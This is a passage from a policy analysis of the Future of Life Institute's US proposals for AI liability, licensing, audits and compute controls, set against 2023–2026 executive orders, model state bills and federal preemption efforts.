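Negligence law would work better here if the court knew about the precaution. A developer that bought it would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. One that skipped it would face a 2% chance of losing $200 million, an expected cost of $4 million, so it would do better to spend the $3 million on the precaution. FLI's best answer is that victims cannot see the design, training and safety decisions made inside a laboratory, as *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues. If victims cannot prove that the developer skipped a precaution, a negligence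 rule gives the developer little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance is another solution. If the law required $500 million of cover, and the 2% were a yearly chance, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. Even the smaller developer would then save money by being careful. But the insurer would need something like an audit to verify the precaution.

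Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, proposed that frontier companies jointly cover catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay, much as state guaranty associations cover claims when an insurer fails. In the example, the other companies would owe the $300 million that the responsible company couldn't pay, so they would have good reason to monitor a careless rival.

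None of this is adequate for an engineered pandemic that kills millions of people. No industry could pay for the damage, and compensation would not help the people who died. The government has to require precautions against harm on that scale in advance, which is the strongest argument for audits or licences as well as liability.

### The 2026 model bills

FLI gave liability its own chapter in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), its response to the Senate's AI roadmap. In a July 2026 paper by Alex Tsalidis, FLI presented the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a bill it drafted that any US state could adopt. The bill would classify developing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting and storing explosives.

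A developer would be strictly liable if its models caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage could be reached cumulatively over twelve months. The developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability would be void.

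The ARCH Act is much narrower than FLI's 2023 proposal, which had no minimum level of harm. The act would not apply to the $500 million accident in the example if the only harm were property damage. It also exempts deployers, which FLI wanted to make jointly liable with developers. Joint liability would apply only among frontier developers, for instance if one trained a model and another fine-tuned it. The bill does not require insurance, so a developer with few assets could still find it cheaper to skip a precaution against a billion-dollar disaster.

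FLI's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), covers lesser harms and keeps deployers jointly liable, but only if the model is defective. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer had guarded against misuse, and whether its testing had been independent and rigorous enough. An independent audit could therefore be used as evidence in a lawsuit, but the bill would not require one before a model's release.

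Under the companion bill, following a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim. The alternative is a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow approved practices from liability. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, discussed that option in *Liability Rules and Standards*. A safe harbour would encourage companies to submit to audits. But FLI's caution seems right for now because, as long as companies can choose their own auditors, a safe harbour would also reward them for choosing lenient ones.

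A model bill has no force until a legislature passes it. In August 2026, Axios described lawsuits under existing law as one of the main near-term routes to redress. The EU has gone further with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Under it, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

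### Causation, open models and innovation

Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove causation. If a terrorist consulted three companies' models and a textbook, a court may never learn which of them made the difference. FLI's product liability bill would make developers keep test results and logs for six years, and would let a court infer that a model was defective if its developer failed to produce them. The bill does not extend that inference to causation, and the ARCH Act has no such rule. FLI would do well to copy the EU directive, which lets a court presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the link is likely.

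Open models are a harder case, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall or monitor the copies. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or anything derived from it. Many companies would probably stop publishing their strongest models. Guha and colleagues warned that restrictions on openness could leave faults undiscovered, since outside researchers find some that developers miss. One project that scans open-source software has identified more than 30,000 problems. The argument for liability is that the developer chose to give up control, and often nobody else could have prevented the harm.

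The wording also needs work. Unlike the special rule for open models, the ARCH Act's general rule has no five-year limit or foreseeability test. If the special rule replaces the general one for those models, a developer that publishes its weights would face less liability than one that keeps them private, which is surely the opposite of what FLI wanted.

The third objection is that liability deters innovation. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. A model that gives cheap medical advice is a plausible example. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by applying only to catastrophes and only to the biggest developers. FLI's summary describes the act as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill applies that figure to the developer. This is a better use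 of a compute threshold than most, because once a company has carried out one such training run, it is liable for all its models capable of catastrophic harm, including efficient ones that needed much less compute.

The product liability bill is less carefully drafted. It covers anyone who has carried out such a run or who controls a frontier model, and it defines a frontier model by its capabilities alone. As algorithms improve, the bill could come to cover the startups that FLI says it wants to protect.

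## What the government did, and how the institute's requests changed

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the four measures, and no federal law required developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. In practice, though, federal officials held back models from two companies in June 2026, within weeks of an executive order that expressly did not authorise licensing.

### From promises to compulsory reports

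On 21 July 2023, two weeks after OSTP stopped taking comments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises on testing covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, so GPT-4 was exempt. Outside testing resembles the audits FLI wanted, but the companies could choose the testers, and the commitments didn't stop them from releasing a model that did badly.

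President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from anyone training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days at full speed. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

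This was close to the registration of hardware and training runs that Tegmark had requested from the Senate six days earlier. It was much weaker than a licence, because a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model. The order did not require outside auditors or address liability.

Commerce started collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed in September to make them quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

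The Office of Science and Technology Policy appears never to have published the National AI Strategy. Executive Order 14110 served much of the same purpose. The Trump administration then held a new consultation and released its own AI Action Plan in July 2025.

### Federal limits on state laws

Audits have advanced further in the states than at the federal level, so federal limits on state law matter a great deal to FLI. Congress tried and failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft recommendations for a single federal policy. He also told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

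The advisers' work led to the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress dated 20 March. The recommendations are close to the opposite of what FLI wanted. The White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also said that states should not regulate AI development, or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law using their models. The White House wanted national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do, but it proposed no compulsory tests or reports.

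The recommendations are not binding, but if Congress adopted them, the Illinois audit law would be at risk because it regulates how companies develop models. FLI's ARCH Act would also be at risk, at least where a criminal or terrorist had misused the model. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so some ordinary product liability claims might survive. CSET suspected that the administration would prefer Congress to stop the states from regulating developers without regulating them itself.

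In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had asked eight members of Congress, including Obernolte, for a licensing regime.

FLI took the other side in a joint letter to the Senate on 16 September, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also signed. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that states could go beyond. The letter does not mention licensing, liability or compute, though a letter from so many groups can include only what all of them accept.

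### Licensing on paper and in practice

In early May 2026 the White House seemed to be moving toward the FDA model that Tegmark had recommended. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the president might give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them.

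A White House official dismissed the report as "speculation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). But the next day Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

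The working group seems to have produced no results. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had also withdrawn a draft order with a voluntary 90-day review. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had urged him to reconsider.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates no working group. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

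1. The government develops classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
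4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers' participation is voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of Order 14409, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order therefore does not require permission to train or release a model, and neither did Order 14110 or the March recommendations. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none.

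Improving algorithms are less of a problem for ability tests than they were for the 10^26 threshold. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify. The NSA is independent of the developers, as FLI wanted auditors to be, but under the order a company can decline the tests or release a model even if it alarms the testers.

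The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still laid the groundwork for a compulsory regime, because one would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. This seems right for hacking, though someone would have to build equivalent tests for biology and loss of control.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". According to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's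 *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Critics with quite different politics agreed that the order was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) said it was voluntary "in name only". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or even who had access to it.

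The comparison with licensing is fair, since both companies needed the government's consent to sell their models freely. But this arrangement differs from the licensing FLI asked for in 2023, which depended on independent evaluators. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same test to every company, or whether they held a model back for safety or political reasons.

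A statute could fix that, and Senator Hawley told reporters he would go further than the order and make reporting and monitoring compulsory. His bill with Senator Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems and require developers to take part. FLI had supported the same two senators' licensing framework in 2023. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, saw a desire for strict AI rules among members of the Congress elected in November, but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

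### Whether the filing had any influence

Nothing on record connects FLI's 2023 filing to any of these actions. The two executive orders and the March recommendations don't mention FLI or the OSTP docket, and no official seems to have credited the filing. Executive orders rarely cite the comments that officials read, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence that the filing had no influence.

The institute's filing probably had little influence on the July commitments. It arrived around the start of that month, and Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, before OSTP asked for comments.

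Order 14110 came late enough for the comments to have influenced it, but it looks more like other organisations' filings than like FLI's requests. Schuett and colleagues had asked for reports on large training runs and identity checks on buyers of compute, and Biden ordered versions of both. Fist and colleagues had suggested a threshold not far below the order's 10^26, while FLI's April brief gave no figure. These similarities may not reflect influence, because many people in Washington were discussing the same ideas in 2023, and the officials who drafted the order could have picked them up without reading the filings.

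If FLI influenced the White House, it was more likely through the pause letter than through this filing, which was one of 491. FLI seems to have thought so too. When it introduced itself to OSTP in 2025, it mentioned the letter and the Asilomar principles but not its earlier filing to the same office.

Aaronson's (2025) study of another consultation, *Talking to a Brick Wall*, gives some idea of what can happen to such comments. Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to ask the public about models whose weights anyone can download, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in February and March 2024. Aaronson listed everyone who replied, sorted them by type, and compared the process with a standard scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. She also looked for evidence that NTIA had used the comments.

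NTIA had asked 52 questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. Aaronson counted 326 distinct comments, 241 of them from individuals, 81 of whom were anonymous. She found that NTIA's final report of July 2024 barely referred to the comments. The only sign she could find that NTIA had used them was a speech in March by the agency's head, Alan Davidson, who said officials had learned to compare the risks of open models with existing risks. NTIA agreed to discuss the consultation with her and then cancelled. She concluded that the agency had informed and consulted the public but done little to involve them.

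The study measures whether officials acknowledged comments, which is easier to observe than whether the comments changed their minds. Davidson's speech suggests that some comments did affect officials' thinking. Aaronson also did not examine how OSTP, a different agency, handled the 2023 replies.

### The 2025 filing

FLI kept asking for all four measures through mid-2024. In February, *FLI Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024) advised the government's standards agency on carrying out Order 14110, including how to red-team models and what risks to treat as unacceptable. *Vision into Action*, FLI's June response to the Senate's AI roadmap, again called for licences. It also asked for government or government-accredited auditors with the power to prohibit a release. These auditors would decide whether a remaining risk is tolerable, a question FLI had left open in April 2023.

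In March 2025, OSTP was collecting ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. FLI's response, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), first called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. Every advanced AI system would need an off-switch that halted it automatically when it behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which normally means they stop unless someone keeps confirming that they may run.

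FLI also proposed a whistleblower programme, reports of critical security incidents within 72 hours, and a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. AI companies would get privileged access to the electricity grid only if they could show they were secure against foreign theft. The argument for this last idea is muddled, because Van Beek mostly discussed attacks on AI systems that help to run the grid, which is a different problem from the theft of models from companies that use a lot of power.

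Two of the four measures from 2023, licensing and control of compute, remain, but only in a proposal about chips. Large clusters running the most dangerous models would need a continuously renewed licence. The chips would switch off if they stopped receiving a signal from an authorised server or detected that they were outside an approved area. This goes much further than the firmware alarm of April 2023. It also makes Ball's objection to controls inside chips more serious, because anyone who took over the authorised servers could shut down a large part of the country's AI. FLI again gave no figure for cluster size, and did not say what an operator would have to do to keep its licence.

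The licence's purpose had also changed, from proving systems safe to keeping American models away from foreign adversaries and terrorists. FLI also asked for export controls on the most dangerous models, even if the developer published the weights. The requests no longer included third-party audits or liability.

Van Beek rewrote the arguments for a new audience. FLI's earlier papers had described losing control of AI as a danger to humanity, but Van Beek presented it as a danger to the presidency, since an uncontrolled system could undermine executive power. Van Beek also proposed that whistleblowers report "ideological bias" as well as negligence, that OSTP work closely with the White House Faith Office, and that the Secretary of Labor track the jobs that AI replaced in each state.

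The Action Plan of July 2025 contains no moratorium and no compulsory off-switches. It does recommend exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, which is the closest it comes to FLI's request for geolocation. OSTP had received more than 10,000 comments, and members of Congress had already proposed location checks for exported chips, so the similarity is weak evidence that FLI influenced the plan.

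### A new position or a new presentation

FLI's federal requests later changed again. In October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. On 4 December 2026 FLI published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that a company runs only internally.

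The table compares FLI's federal requests since 2024. The last column combines the September letter with FLI's summary of the December proposal.

| Measure | June 2024 | March 2025 | September–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | For the most advanced general-purpose systems | For chips only | Not mentioned |
| Third-party audits | Auditors could block a release | Missing | Compulsory audits, and tests before use |
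| Liability | A full chapter | Missing | Not mentioned, but in FLI's model state bills |
| Compute | A chapter on compute security and exports | Chips that stop working without a licence | Not mentioned |

One reading is that FLI changed its position. In 2023 it mainly wanted to let developers release powerful systems if they could prove them safe. By 2025 its first request was to stop some systems from being built, and it had dropped audits and liability, the two measures that deal with systems headed for public release. The 2025 statement and the 2026 act both include prohibitions, which suggests that FLI did not propose the moratorium only as a tactic in one filing.

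The other reading is that FLI changed its emphasis to suit its audience. It had wanted a moratorium since the pause letter, and Tegmark's 2023 licensing plan already amounted to a ban on uncontrollable AI. Audits came back in 2026, as did liability in the state bills, so FLI evidently still supported both. It had good reason to leave them out in 2025, because Trump had just revoked an order that required only reports, and he was unlikely to replace it with something stricter. Van Beek knew the audience well after 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, who was by then the Republican leader in the Senate.

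The second reading explains the 2025 filing better. Prohibition was an old request that FLI made more prominent, while the language about the presidency and religion has no real counterpart in its 2023 papers. Licensing is the most likely real change, because FLI has resumed asking the federal government for audits but not for licensing. Whether even this is a real change depends on how the AI Threat Prevention Act would work. If the act barred developers from deploying systems that failed its tests, it would have much the same effect as licensing.
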